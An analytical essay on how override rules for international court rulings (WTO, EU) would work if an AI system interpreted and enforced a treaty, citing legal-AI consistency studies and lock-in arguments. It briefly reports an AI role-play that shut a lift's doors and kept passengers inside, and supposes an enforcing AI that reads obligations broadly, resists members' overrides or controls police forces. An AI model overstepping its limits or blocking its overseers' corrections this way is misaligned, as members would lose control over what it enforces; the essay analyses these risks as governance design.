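The difficulty of overriding rulings may have contributed to the blockade. EU governments can correct many rulings by rewriting legislation, so a government with a grievance has something to try before it attacks the court. WTO members had no comparable option in practice. Van den Bossche counts their inability to correct alleged errors among the causes of the crisis, though he thinks the deeper causes were economic nationalism and a preference for acting alone. He also notes that the Bush and Obama administrations had already raised most of the American complaints. The override rules were the same under all three presidents, so they cannot explain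 why only the Trump administration shut the body down.

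## What changes when an AI system interprets and enforces the agreement

The United States could disable the Appellate Body because any member could veto the new judges it needed. Governments can usually ignore a ruling without consequences because someone else would have to enforce it. In an AI-enforced agreement, an AI system interprets the terms and applies the consequences without further consent from the members. Such a system might not need new judges or much cooperation from governments, so members could be unable to override its interpretations or escape them.

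### From sensor to penalty

Suppose the five states around the lake replace their three judges with an AI system, and each pays €100 million into a deposit that the system controls. The system would work in four steps:

1. It monitors conduct. Sensors in the water show that a fish farm is releasing untreated waste.
2. It reads the text and works out whether "industrial discharge" includes waste from fish farms.
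3. It decides whether there is a breach, for example by checking whether the farm releases more than the agreement allows.
4. It imposes the consequence, taking €1 million a day from the state's deposit until the farm treats its waste.

International judges usually do only the second and third steps. They wait for someone to bring a case, and governments or national courts then have to act on the ruling. The AI system would apply its reading to every fish farm on the lake, including those nobody had complained about.

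No known treaty is interpreted and enforced by an AI system. The nearest real examples are in private disputes. In an April 2026 lecture, the law professor Eric Posner described new AI-driven arbitration platforms, including one from the American Arbitration Association, that promise faster and much cheaper decisions (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). AI may therefore spread in private arbitration before it does in courts.

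Some judges already use AI as an aid. One American appeals judge asked language models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the answer did not decide the case. Other judges are wary. In February 2026 another appeals court quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

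### The argument that AI could make institutions last

The fullest argument that AI could make an agreement permanent is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman first released in 2022. They assume that somebody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that people could then build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years:

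- People could store a detailed goal as digital data. Error correction and copies in many places would keep it intact.
- They could give the institution's work to AI systems that share the goal, instead of to humans with interests of their own.
- An institution that began with uncontested military and economic power could prevent anyone from disrupting it.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and third points solid and the second less certain. They claim only that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone is likely to build them.

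In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also published by the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill applies the argument to constitutions and treaties. A dominant government could train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, give it control over the police and army, and store copies of the AGI in several places. Two countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could verify that all the military and law-enforcement AI systems and robots on both sides would obey the treaty. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, given better methods for understanding the inner workings of AI models. He expects some such treaties to appeal to both sides, because they could avoid the damage of war or economic conflict.

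These writers use "lock-in" more broadly than lawyers worried about an irreversible ruling would. They call a feature of the world locked in once uncertainty about its long-run outcome has fallen greatly, which includes a rule that people could change but never will. Finnveden and colleagues also describe institutions that are stable against everything except approved sources of change, such as a democratic vote. An AI-enforced agreement could therefore last for a very long time and still let its members override particular rulings.

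### Cases the founders did not foresee

Cases that the founders never considered will arise under any long-lived agreement. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing an AI system with the text. Before the agreement takes effect, the system would discuss many borderline cases with the founders. When a new question came up years later, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it the relevant facts and ask for a decision. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

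Even a fresh copy has to learn about the new situation, and what it learns might change how it understands the goal. Finnveden and colleagues accept that such a change can be hard to distinguish from a sensible response to new facts. They suggest three warning signs:

- The new reading plainly contradicts the stated goal.
- A less-informed copy, given a fair summary of the new reading, is confident that it breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken.
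- Copies reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they hear the arguments.

An institution could look for these signs by briefing several copies of its AI system in different ways and comparing their answers. If the copies still disagreed, it could choose an imperfect but safe option. A very cautious institution could stop its systems from considering the question again.

These checks would not necessarily help the four fish-farming states. Suppose the founders never discussed fish farms, and every fresh copy classifies fish-farm waste as industrial discharge. The copies' answers match and do not contradict the text, so none of the warning signs appears. Comparing copies can remove random errors, but not a tendency that all the copies share. The method would preserve the original system's reading, which could surprise the members just as a court's reading can.

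One objection to the lock-in argument is that human societies have always changed and will probably go on changing. MacAskill replies that past rulers died and could not control their successors' values, and that AI could remove both limits. A second objection is that nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI system a chosen goal. Finnveden and colleagues agree, but they think lock-in requires solving only a simpler version of this problem, because a dominant institution could use systems that were slow, expensive and no more capable than humans.

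For treaties, the assumption of dominance is a bigger difficulty. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power. The WTO never had such backing and could not make the United States accept its rulings. The argument is therefore strongest for states that hand over control of their armed forces, and much weaker for a trade agreement whose members keep theirs.

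### Whether today's models give stable answers

An AI system that answered the same question differently each time could not make any reading permanent by itself. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested three language models for this inconsistency on 500 American appeals cases in which the judges had disagreed. They summarised the facts and each side's arguments, then asked each model 20 times about each case which party should win, using settings meant to make the answers as predictable as possible. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers in 10.6 percent of the cases, GPT-4o in 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4 percent.

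A legal expert compared some of the contradictory answers and found no unsound legal analysis. The answers differed only because the models weighted the arguments differently from run to run.

Members could stop such variation by making the first answer a binding precedent, but this could make a chance result permanent. Suppose a model would find for the fish farms in 14 runs out of 20. The first run would then have a 30 percent chance of going against them. If overriding that answer takes unanimity, the fifth state can keep it in place, even though the system would usually decide the other way. Taking the majority answer from many runs would make it less likely that an unusual result becomes the precedent.

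The wording of the question can matter even more. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 short scenarios about whether an insurance policy covered a loss. They asked about each scenario in nine ways, such as changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" or asking whether the model agreed that the person was *not* covered. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same judgment under all nine wordings.

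That figure understates the best model's consistency. GPT-4 gave the same judgment under all nine wordings in only five of the 138 scenarios, but it did so under at least seven wordings in 125 of them. Some of the wordings contained double negatives that would confuse people too. Purushothama and colleagues also deliberately chose models with little training beyond the basic stages, and both studies used models that developers have since replaced. Newer systems may be much more consistent.

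If the wording of a question still affects the system's answer, however, whoever writes the question has some power over the ruling. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone rephrases a question until the model gives the answer they want. In an AI-enforced agreement, members would need to control who could question the system and in what form.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tests how far an AI judge's ruling depends on the quality of the advocates. The study took 15 cases on which appeal judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and had AI advocates of varying quality argue both sides before AI judges. A judge should respond to good arguments, but one that is too easily persuaded would favour members that can afford the best advocates. The paper cites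 earlier research in which larger models and those trained to reason at length were harder to persuade.

### Whether they would follow an expansive precedent

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Shivam Saran used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges. The model decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, and they varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent but not on sympathy. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment behaved more like the model.

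Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o act more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it to consider sympathy. It still treated sympathy as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that they had the language model Claude write and then lightly edited. In a later experiment on which country's or state's law should apply to a dispute, the judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and correctly.

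A model that follows precedent closely could be worse than a human judge for members that dislike an expansive ruling. Once the first case had brought fish farms under the agreement, the model would keep them covered, whereas a human judge might make an exception for a struggling village. But following precedent protects a narrow ruling just as well, and one war crimes case is too little evidence to show how a model would treat years of its own rulings.

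*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports another experiment, on criminal sentencing, in which every model tested stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. This is good evidence of consistency but weaker evidence of good judgment, because a program that always gave the average sentence would get a perfect score on this measure.

There is less evidence on whether AI systems tend to read rules broadly. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a dialogue in which GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot from letting a human come to harm through inaction. Passengers had told GPT-4 about a lockdown during a deadly epidemic. When another couple asked to go to the lobby, it shut the doors and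 kept them inside for their own safety, though it later let them out.

That is a very broad reading of a duty to prevent harm, but it comes from a single conversation with an old model. He and colleagues also tested two remedies on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. They rewrote ambiguous rules to make them clearer, and they gave the models instructions for interpreting rules, much like the conventions courts have for reading statutes. Both remedies made a panel of models agree significantly more often, though the models could still all agree on a broad reading.

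None of these experiments had a model interpret the same agreement over a long series of cases while members tried to override it. Coan and Surden (2025) list the difficulty of amendment among the features that distinguish constitutional interpretation, and the experiments leave that feature out. The experiments show that models can give unstable answers to hard questions and can follow precedent closely, but not whether an AI adjudicator would gradually expand the members' obligations.

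### Which ways round a ruling would remain

The experience of the EU and the WTO suggests which of the current ways to get around a ruling would still work if an AI system interpreted and enforced the agreement. This is an inference, because no such system exists to test it on.

**Blocking appointments.** An AI system does not retire, so members could not shut it down by refusing to replace it. But it would need computers, electricity, security updates and access to the sensors. If all its computers were in one country, that country's government could switch it off. MacAskill's proposal to store copies in several places would make this harder.

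Members might still veto updates, and the effect of a veto depends on whether the old version keeps running. If the system has to stop without an approved update, one dissatisfied member can disable it, as the United States did with the Appellate Body. If the old version continues, as EU judges do until their successors arrive, a veto preserves the existing interpretations. The fifth lake state would then have a reason to block any update that might exclude fish farms.

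**Refusing to comply.** A state cannot refuse a fine that the system takes from a deposit. But at €1 million a day, a deposit of €100 million lasts 100 days, after which the state has to decide whether to pay in more. A state might also prefer paying the fines to changing its conduct, as the United States did when it paid for a breach of copyright rules and left its law unchanged. Automatic penalties would make disobedience more expensive, but they would prevent it only if the system controlled enough money or force. A government could also interfere earlier by blocking the system's sensors.

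States would find it harder to comply narrowly. In the earlier pension example, a government avoided most of the cost of a ruling by paying only the people who sued. An AI system that monitored every pension would pay everyone entitled to the money.

Automatic enforcement could make overrides more common by raising the stakes of each ruling. In the pollution example, a state that would gain two points from correcting a ruling did not try, because negotiating was as bad as losing three points. If automatic enforcement doubles the value of each point and negotiating is no more burdensome than before, the gain is worth four of the old points, which is more than three, so the state will take part. The irreversible range doesn't change, because the ruling's supporters also have twice as much to lose. But fewer rulings outside that range would survive just because nobody tried to correct them.

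**Relying on national courts.** In *Ajos*, Danish judges could refuse to apply an EU ruling because the case was before them. An AI system that takes money straight from a deposit doesn't need a national judge to apply its rulings. A national court could still order its government to stop paying into the deposit or to disconnect equipment on its territory, but a government that obeyed would be openly breaking the agreement.

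If the lake agreement lets a state leave after a year's notice and take back its deposit, an unpopular ruling may drive members out. If the system treats leaving as a breach and keeps the deposit, a state that leaves loses up to €100 million. Under the kind of treaty MacAskill describes, a government's own police and military robots might enforce the treaty against it if it tried to leave. The system would also interpret the clause on leaving, so members who wanted to leave because of one ruling might first have to override the system's ruling on that clause.

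Whether members can persuade an AI adjudicator to change its interpretation depends on who can alter the model. If only the members can alter it, and only unanimously, self-correction is no easier than an override. If the company that built the system can alter it alone, the company can change what the agreement means, and any government with influence over the company has an advantage. If the system learns from new cases, members can keep arguing for a different reading, but its interpretation may also drift in ways that none of them chose. Finnveden and colleagues propose resets to counter drift, but these would also erase whatever the system had learned from the members' arguments.

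### More rulings, no retirements and better predictions

An AI system could also make rulings far faster than members could review them. If the lake system decides 20 questions a day and the states meet once a year, it will make 7,300 decisions between meetings. If most members object to only one in a hundred, they will have 73 to correct and may have time to negotiate over only three or four. States will also have started to rely on the uncorrected rulings, for example by building treatment plants, which gives them a reason to defend rulings they would once have opposed.

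In the pollution example, a court extended a treaty from 30 to 90 percent of factories in four steps. A human court would probably take years to do this, and governments could protest or appoint different judges along the way. An AI system might take all four steps between two meetings.

Human courts also change as judges retire. In the same example, one new judge was enough to narrow a reading that the members could not have overridden. A single AI model that never changed would remove this way of narrowing a reading.

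Members would probably want to replace an old model eventually, which could change many readings of the agreement at once. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's hard cases, replacing one of the three main models with another would have changed the answer roughly 21 to 30 percent of the time. Some of those changes would have come from models that also gave different answers when asked the same question again, but members would still have good reason to fight over the choice of model.

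Third, an AI system might predict how members would vote. In the voting model, uncertainty about one state's position could make cautious judges stop at 50, even though a ruling at 60 had an even chance of standing. A system that knew the state's position could rule at 60 when that would stand and at 50 otherwise, for an average of 55.

Prediction is dangerous in this way only if the system tends to read the agreement broadly. Training could create that tendency by accident, for example if developers rewarded the system for detecting more breaches. Counting each override as a mistake would not reliably correct it, because members will hardly ever manage an override that takes unanimity, and the system would get almost no signal even when most of them dislike its rulings. The same predictions could help members if the system had to report, before ruling, how many governments were likely to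 object.

### What AI mediators could do

AI could also make overrides easier to negotiate. An AI mediator could compare the concerns of dozens of governments and look for package deals that human diplomats would miss. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI might help countries keep their promises, because countries that disagree could design a system to represent their compromise and give it the power to enforce the terms.

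Suppose keeping fish farms under the lake agreement is worth €300 million to the fifth state, and excluding them is worth €400 million to the other four. If the four paid the fifth any amount between those figures to give up the farms, every state could be better off. They might still fail to agree because each side conceals how much it would pay or accept, or because the fifth state doubts that the others would keep paying for ten years. A mediator given both figures in confidence could propose €350 million, and the enforcement system could transfer the money automatically. The deal could still fail, because the states might misstate their figures to get a better price.

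However, if the ruling is worth €500 million to the fifth state, the other four cannot offer it enough. A mediator could save them years of pointless negotiation, but the fifth state would still refuse and the ruling would stand.

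## Override rules for an AI-enforced agreement

The fifth lake state could refuse every offer because an override needed its consent. States drafting an AI-enforced agreement could choose a different override rule, and governments and scholars have devised several for human adjudicators.

These rules would work very differently in the seven-state pollution treaty. The states prefer readings under which the treaty covers 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90 percent of factories, respectively. They originally agreed on 30 percent, but the adjudicator, now an AI system, has ruled that the treaty covers 60 percent. Suppose the state that prefers 90 percent brought the case and the state that prefers 10 percent lost it.

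| Rule | Human precedent | What happens to the ruling at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| All seven must agree to change it | EU treaty amendment | It stands |
| Five of seven can change it | Qualified majority in the EU | They can cut it back, but not as far as 40 |
| Everyone except the two disputants must agree to change it | "Consensus minus two", turned into an override rule | It stands, because the state at 60 objects |
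| Everyone except the two disputants must agree before it takes effect | "Consensus minus two", as governments discussed it | It never takes effect, and 30 remains |
| The two disputants can delete it | US–Chile proposals | It stands unless the state at 90 gives way |
| An advisory group can recommend a change by consensus | Molina text | It stands, with the objections on record |
| Members choose between 30 and 60 by majority | Proposals to refer questions to members | 30 wins by four votes to three |
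| It lapses unless a majority confirms it | A milder form of the GATT's adoption rule | It lapses, and 30 remains |

### "Consensus minus two"

Under the GATT, the losing government could veto a panel report. A "consensus minus two" rule would have removed that veto by letting the other members adopt the report without the consent of either disputant. Lamp reports that governments came close to accepting the idea in the early 1980s and discussed it again in the negotiations that created the WTO.

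Some negotiators feared that a losing government would get a friendly government to object on its behalf. Australia's delegate worried that the rule would exclude the governments that understood the case best. Others thought a government would be less willing to carry out a report that members had adopted over its objections. Automatic enforcement would make that willingness matter less, although the losing government could still leave the agreement.

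The proposal concerned the adoption of reports, so a single objection from outside the dispute would have stopped a ruling. In the pollution treaty, the states at 20, 30 and 40 all prefer 30 to 60, and any of them could block the ruling. If drafters used the same formula for overrides, a single objection would save the ruling. The state at 90 could not vote, but the state at 60 would object to the override for its own reasons. A ruling with two supporters would then be safe unless both were disputants.

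### Deletions and recorded objections

From 2002, the United States and Chile proposed ways to give WTO members more control over rulings. Under the most radical proposal, the two sides in a dispute could agree to delete parts of the adjudicators' report. A government that disliked an interpretation would have needed to persuade only its opponent to delete it, and would not have had to propose a replacement.

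In the pollution treaty, the state at 90 has no reason of its own to delete a ruling it won, but it might give in to pressure from the state at 10 if that state is its largest customer. The state at 60 would then lose a ruling it liked without having any say. Other WTO members feared that powerful governments would use the procedure to apply this kind of pressure.

Deleting a passage from a ruling would also achieve less with an AI system. Lawyers could no longer cite the passage, but a model that had based its interpretation on the treaty's text would probably reach the same interpretation in the next case. To prevent this, the disputants would need the power to tell the system not to use that interpretation, and such an instruction would affect every other member.

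The February 2024 Molina text, named after the Guatemalan diplomat who led informal talks on WTO reform, would create an Advisory Working Group of members to discuss contested interpretations. The group could recommend an authoritative interpretation, or recommend that members agree not to treat a ruling as "persuasive". Either would require consensus, which is stricter than the three-quarters majority in Article IX:2. If the group could not agree, it would record the different views and how many members held each.

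The states at 60 and 90 would block both kinds of recommendation. The record would show that five of the seven states wanted a narrower reading and four would rather return to 30. Human judges could decide how much weight to give these objections, but the drafters of an AI-enforced agreement would have to specify this in the system's instructions. Requiring the system to abandon any reading that a majority opposed would amount to a majority override, but the objections would have no effect if the system had to ignore them. One compromise would be to have a fresh copy of the system read the objections and reconsider the question.

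### Referring questions to the members

An adjudicator could also ask the members what the agreement means before it rules. Lamp imagines a procedure that would let one judge or one party to a dispute send a question to all WTO members. They would choose between several readings, and the one with the most votes would bind the parties to that dispute. It would govern later cases only if it had the support of three-quarters of the members. A government that gained from an earlier ruling could no longer count on keeping the benefit, since its next opponent could put the question to a vote. Lamp calls the idea unrealistic because WTO members are so reluctant to vote.

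*The Dispute Settlement Crisis in the World Trade Organization* (Payosova, Hufbauer and Schott, 2018) proposes that the Appellate Body send unclear questions to the responsible WTO committee, with a three-quarters vote of the members as a last resort. It also considers letting judges leave a question undecided if negotiators made the text ambiguous on purpose. But governments would disagree about which ambiguities were deliberate, and the rules would become less predictable.

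An AI system could find some of the unclear questions by checking its own consistency. For example, it could answer each new question 20 times and refer the question to the members if fewer than 18 answers agreed. This would catch a question on which the answers split 14 to 6, but it would miss a reading that every run produced but the members found surprising. Each member would therefore also need the right to refer a question, perhaps with the support of a second member so that no member could delay every fine alone.

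The result can depend on which options the members vote on and how they count the votes. Suppose they choose among readings of 30, 45 and 60. The states at 10, 20 and 30 vote for 30, those at 40 and 50 vote for 45, and those at 60 and 90 vote for 60, so 30 wins with three votes. If the members instead compared the readings in pairs, 45 would beat 30 by four votes to three and beat 60 by five to two.

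### Rulings that lapse unless members confirm them

Only the states at 50, 60 and 90 are closer to 60 than to 30. If a new reading needs four votes to stay in force, the ruling at 60 lapses and the original bargain returns.

What happens to a ruling by default can matter more than the number of votes required. If the ruling stands until five states agree to change it, the states cannot return to 30, because the state at 50 refuses. If the ruling needs five states to confirm it, it lapses, because it is two votes short. The GATT had the strictest form of the second rule, because confirmation required consensus.

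Requiring majority confirmation would still let the adjudicator extend the treaty a little. The state at 40 prefers any reading between 30 and 50 to a return to 30. A ruling at 49 would therefore win the votes of the states at 40, 50, 60 and 90.

A system that makes 7,300 decisions a year would overwhelm its members if they had to confirm each one. They could require confirmation only for new interpretations of the agreement, and vote on one only if two states objected within, say, 60 days.

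More seriously, states could vote to excuse their own breaches. In the lake agreement, four of the five states have fish farms and would let the ruling against them lapse, even if the adjudicator had read the text correctly. The fifth state would then lose drinking-water protection that the agreement may have promised.

### Moving rules out of the treaty

Some of these problems arise because a treaty contains detailed rules that its members can change only unanimously. Scharpf discusses a remedy proposed by the legal scholar Dieter Grimm, who would limit the EU treaties to the matters a constitution normally covers, such as institutions, powers and basic rights. The rest would become ordinary European law, which a legislature can amend.

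Scharpf's own version is narrower. It would add a clause under which lawsuits over economic freedoms such as free movement could rest only on EU legislation, not directly on the treaties. People could still challenge nationality discrimination. Existing market legislation would remain in force, but the court could no longer use those treaty articles to issue interpretations that the legislature can't change.

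Scharpf's precedent is the US Supreme Court, which used the Constitution to strike down many economic laws in the early twentieth century. The court reversed itself in 1937, after Roosevelt's landslide re-election and under threat of a plan to add new judges. Scharpf does not expect the EU court to face similar pressure, so he proposes a treaty amendment. But governments that benefit from the current case law could veto the amendment.

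Drafters of a new agreement would not have this problem, because nobody would yet have a ruling to protect. They could put a few principles in a core text that takes unanimity to amend, and definitions such as "industrial discharge" in a rulebook that five of seven states can rewrite. They would have to tell the AI system to decide cases under the rulebook alone. If the system could apply the core principles directly, its interpretation of them could be as hard to change as the core text.

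Scharpf would let outvoted governments opt out of majority decisions. If five states cut the ruling from 60 to 45, the states at 60 and 90 could keep applying 60 to their own factories. An opt-out protects a state that mainly wants to keep its own rules, but not one that wants its neighbours to pollute less. Scharpf recognises that opt-outs can undermine some common rules, so he would let a measure's supporters choose a stricter procedure that allows no opt-outs.

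### Who can change the model

Suppose the treaty allows five of the seven states to override a ruling, and five vote to cut the required coverage from 60 percent to 45. The AI system is still instructed to enforce 60 percent, and changing its instructions requires the consent of all seven states. The states at 60 and 90 refuse. The treaty now requires 45 percent coverage, but the system continues to fine states that cover less than 60 percent.

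Making the treaty text easy to amend doesn't help if the system's instructions are harder to change, because members need to do both to override a ruling. The opposite mismatch is also dangerous. If amending the text takes unanimity but four states can edit the instructions, those four can change what the system enforces without amending the treaty.

| Votes to change the text | Votes to change the model or its instructions | Votes needed to change what the system enforces |
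|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 4 | 4, because changing the model is enough |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | No separate vote, because the system must apply a valid override at once | 5 |

The last arrangement is the simplest for the members, but the system would still have to interpret the override. If the members excluded "fish farms", it might decide that a hatchery was not a fish farm. Similarly, EU governments added treaty clauses to protect national health and education systems, but the judges kept applying the free-movement rules. Members could reduce this risk by testing the proposed wording on a copy of the system, using a hundred old cases, before voting.

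The system should also not be the only judge of whether an override is valid. In 1999 the United States resisted the EC's proposed interpretation by arguing that it was an amendment. An AI system with the power to decide whether an interpretation is an amendment could reject the members' correction of its own ruling. The members could avoid this by making a certified vote count conclusive proof that an override is valid.

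If engineers spent 90 days checking an update after the override vote, a state fined €1 million a day would lose €90 million of its €100 million deposit before the change took effect. The system could hold disputed fines separately during that time and return them if the override removed the breach.

Security is a reason to make the model hard to change, since any route for updates is also a route for tampering. But security does not require unanimity. With a threshold signature, an established cryptographic technique, seven states could each hold one key, and the system would accept an update only if at least five of them approved it. A single government could neither alter the system nor block a correction, and a hacker with one stolen key could not alter it either. The rule would work only if nobody could change the system another way, including the company that built the model and the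 country that housed its computers.

### Expiry and suspension

The members could give the system a five-year mandate, after which it would stop unless they renewed the mandate. This might let them make a correction that they could not make through an override.

Suppose each state prefers keeping the system to losing it only if the ruling is within 35 points of its favourite reading. At 60, the ruling is too broad for the states at 10 and 20, so only the other five would vote to renew. If renewal takes six votes, the ruling's supporters need one more. Narrowing the ruling to 55 would win over the state at 20 without losing the state at 90, since both are exactly 35 points away. Under a six-vote override rule with no deadline, the ruling would stay at 60. The deadline gives the ruling's critics leverage because its supporters risk losing the whole system, much as critics of the European farm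 policy gained leverage when the money ran out in 1984.

If renewal required unanimity, the system would lapse, whatever it ruled, because the favourite readings of the states at 10 and 90 are 80 points apart and no ruling can be within 35 points of both. The renewal threshold therefore has to be low enough for the agreement to survive. The members also need to decide what happens to old rulings, because replacing the system will correct nothing if the new model must follow all of its predecessor's interpretations.

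Members would also need a way to suspend the system quickly if it malfunctioned. If suspension took unanimity, a state that gained from the malfunction could block the suspension. But if one state could suspend the system indefinitely, it could refuse to turn it back on until the others agreed to change an interpretation. Lamp thinks the United States may have gained this kind of leverage by disabling the Appellate Body. When the Canadian official John O'Neill asked other delegations what they would do if the United States demanded that zeroing be allowed again, some said they could never agree. He replied that, realistically, they would then have no Appellate Body.

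A time limit on suspensions would help. For example, any state could be allowed to suspend penalties for 30 days once a year, with four votes needed for a longer suspension. Seven states acting in turn could still stop the penalties for 210 days a year. Requiring two states to request each suspension, and letting each state join only one request a year, would reduce this to 90 days. The system could also keep monitoring factories and recording breaches during a suspension, so that a state could not use the pause to pollute without consequences.

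### What draft agreements on AI provide

Recent proposals for international agreements on AI involve some of the same choices, although they rely on people for enforcement. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on catastrophic risks from AI. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China stop the development of AI far more capable than humans.

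An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues want changes to need approval from only a few parties so that the agreement can adapt quickly. If each government had an independent 5 percent chance of objecting, two governments would agree about 90 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for 27 governments. But the United States and China are rivals, so they may object more often. The two countries could also change the rules for every other member. Scher and colleagues expect the Council to admit other powerful states, and each new member would add a veto wherever the Council decided by consensus.

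The draft already requires consensus in the Council for a surprise inspection of a suspected site. If the suspected state sits on the Council and can vote, it can block the inspection. The state under inspection must also approve the inspectors. The United States used a similar power over appointments to disable the Appellate Body. The draft reduces this danger by having a technical body keep lists of approved inspectors. It also limits each country to 20 surprise inspections a year, and changing that limit would take consensus too.

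Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. They suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a research field with years of success in making AI systems safe. An AI system that enforced the agreement would have to decide when those conditions were met, unless the members kept that decision for themselves.

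The draft also shows why some rules need to be easy to change. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit that members could adjust later. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued, after two years a training run at the same limit could produce a system that would have needed nine times as much computing at the start. A member that vetoed a lower limit would therefore allow more dangerous systems than the original agreement did. The draft also restricts research to try to slow this change.

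Both this draft and an earlier one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), draw on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty took effect in 1970, and Article X required its members to decide by majority after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Article X also lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. If an AI system made that decision instead, a state might be unable to leave just when it most wanted to.

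### The case for high thresholds

An easy override also harms some states. Simple majority rule would let four states raise the pollution treaty's coverage from 30 to 40 percent of factories without any ruling by the adjudicator. The states that prefer 10, 20 and 30 percent agreed to 30, and might never have joined if they had expected the increase.

A high threshold also makes promises more credible. Suppose a state is considering an expensive treatment plant that is worth building only if its neighbours remain bound for ten years. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that a majority will loosen the rules, the rules have only a 35 percent chance of lasting that long. If a higher threshold lowers the annual chance to 1 percent, they have a 90 percent chance.

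Scharpf, who wants more majority voting in the EU, accepts that it can become tyranny. He thinks a vote is fair when every government gains from a common rule and they disagree only about the details. A majority can then stop governments from holding out for small advantages. If a decision leaves a government worse off than having no new rule, he thinks that government has good reason to reject it as illegitimate. His example is the EU's decision, passed by qualified majority, to relocate 120,000 refugees from Greece and Italy. Governments in central and eastern Europe challenged its legitimacy, and by 2016 they had done very little to carry it out. An outvoted state might not be able to hold back like this under an AI-enforced agreement, so it has more reason to insist on a veto before joining.

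The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). As a decision requires more votes, each member is less likely to suffer from a decision it opposed, but reaching agreement takes more effort. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the expected harm from such decisions and the effort of reaching agreement. The following figures are invented to show how this works for seven states.

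| Votes required | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| 5 | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| 6 | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| 7 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Five votes is best here, but AI could strengthen the case for a high threshold in two ways. If automatic enforcement doubled the cost of being outvoted, the totals would be 64, 44, 36 and 50, and six votes would be best. If AI mediators instead halved the cost of deciding, the totals would be 32, 22, 18 and 25, and six would again be best.

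But the zero in the last row is correct only if nothing can change without the members' consent, and an adjudicator can change what the agreement requires without it. After the ruling at 60, four states are worse off than under the original bargain, although the other members haven't outvoted them. Unanimity protects each state from the other members, but it also prevents those four from undoing the ruling.

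In this example, a five-vote override would protect the states from both dangers fairly well. No five states would agree to move the original bargain of 30 in either direction, but five would agree to lower the ruling of 60. If the states had different preferences, the same threshold might protect an unpopular ruling or leave the original bargain open to change.

Drafters could instead set different thresholds for restoring a rule and rewriting it. Four states could cancel a new reading and return to the previous one, but any other change would need all seven. The majority could then take the treaty from 60 back to 30, but not to 40 or 10. This would work best where the members had already settled on a reading. The lake states had never discussed fish farms, so they would first have to agree whether the earlier rule exempted the farms or had always covered them.
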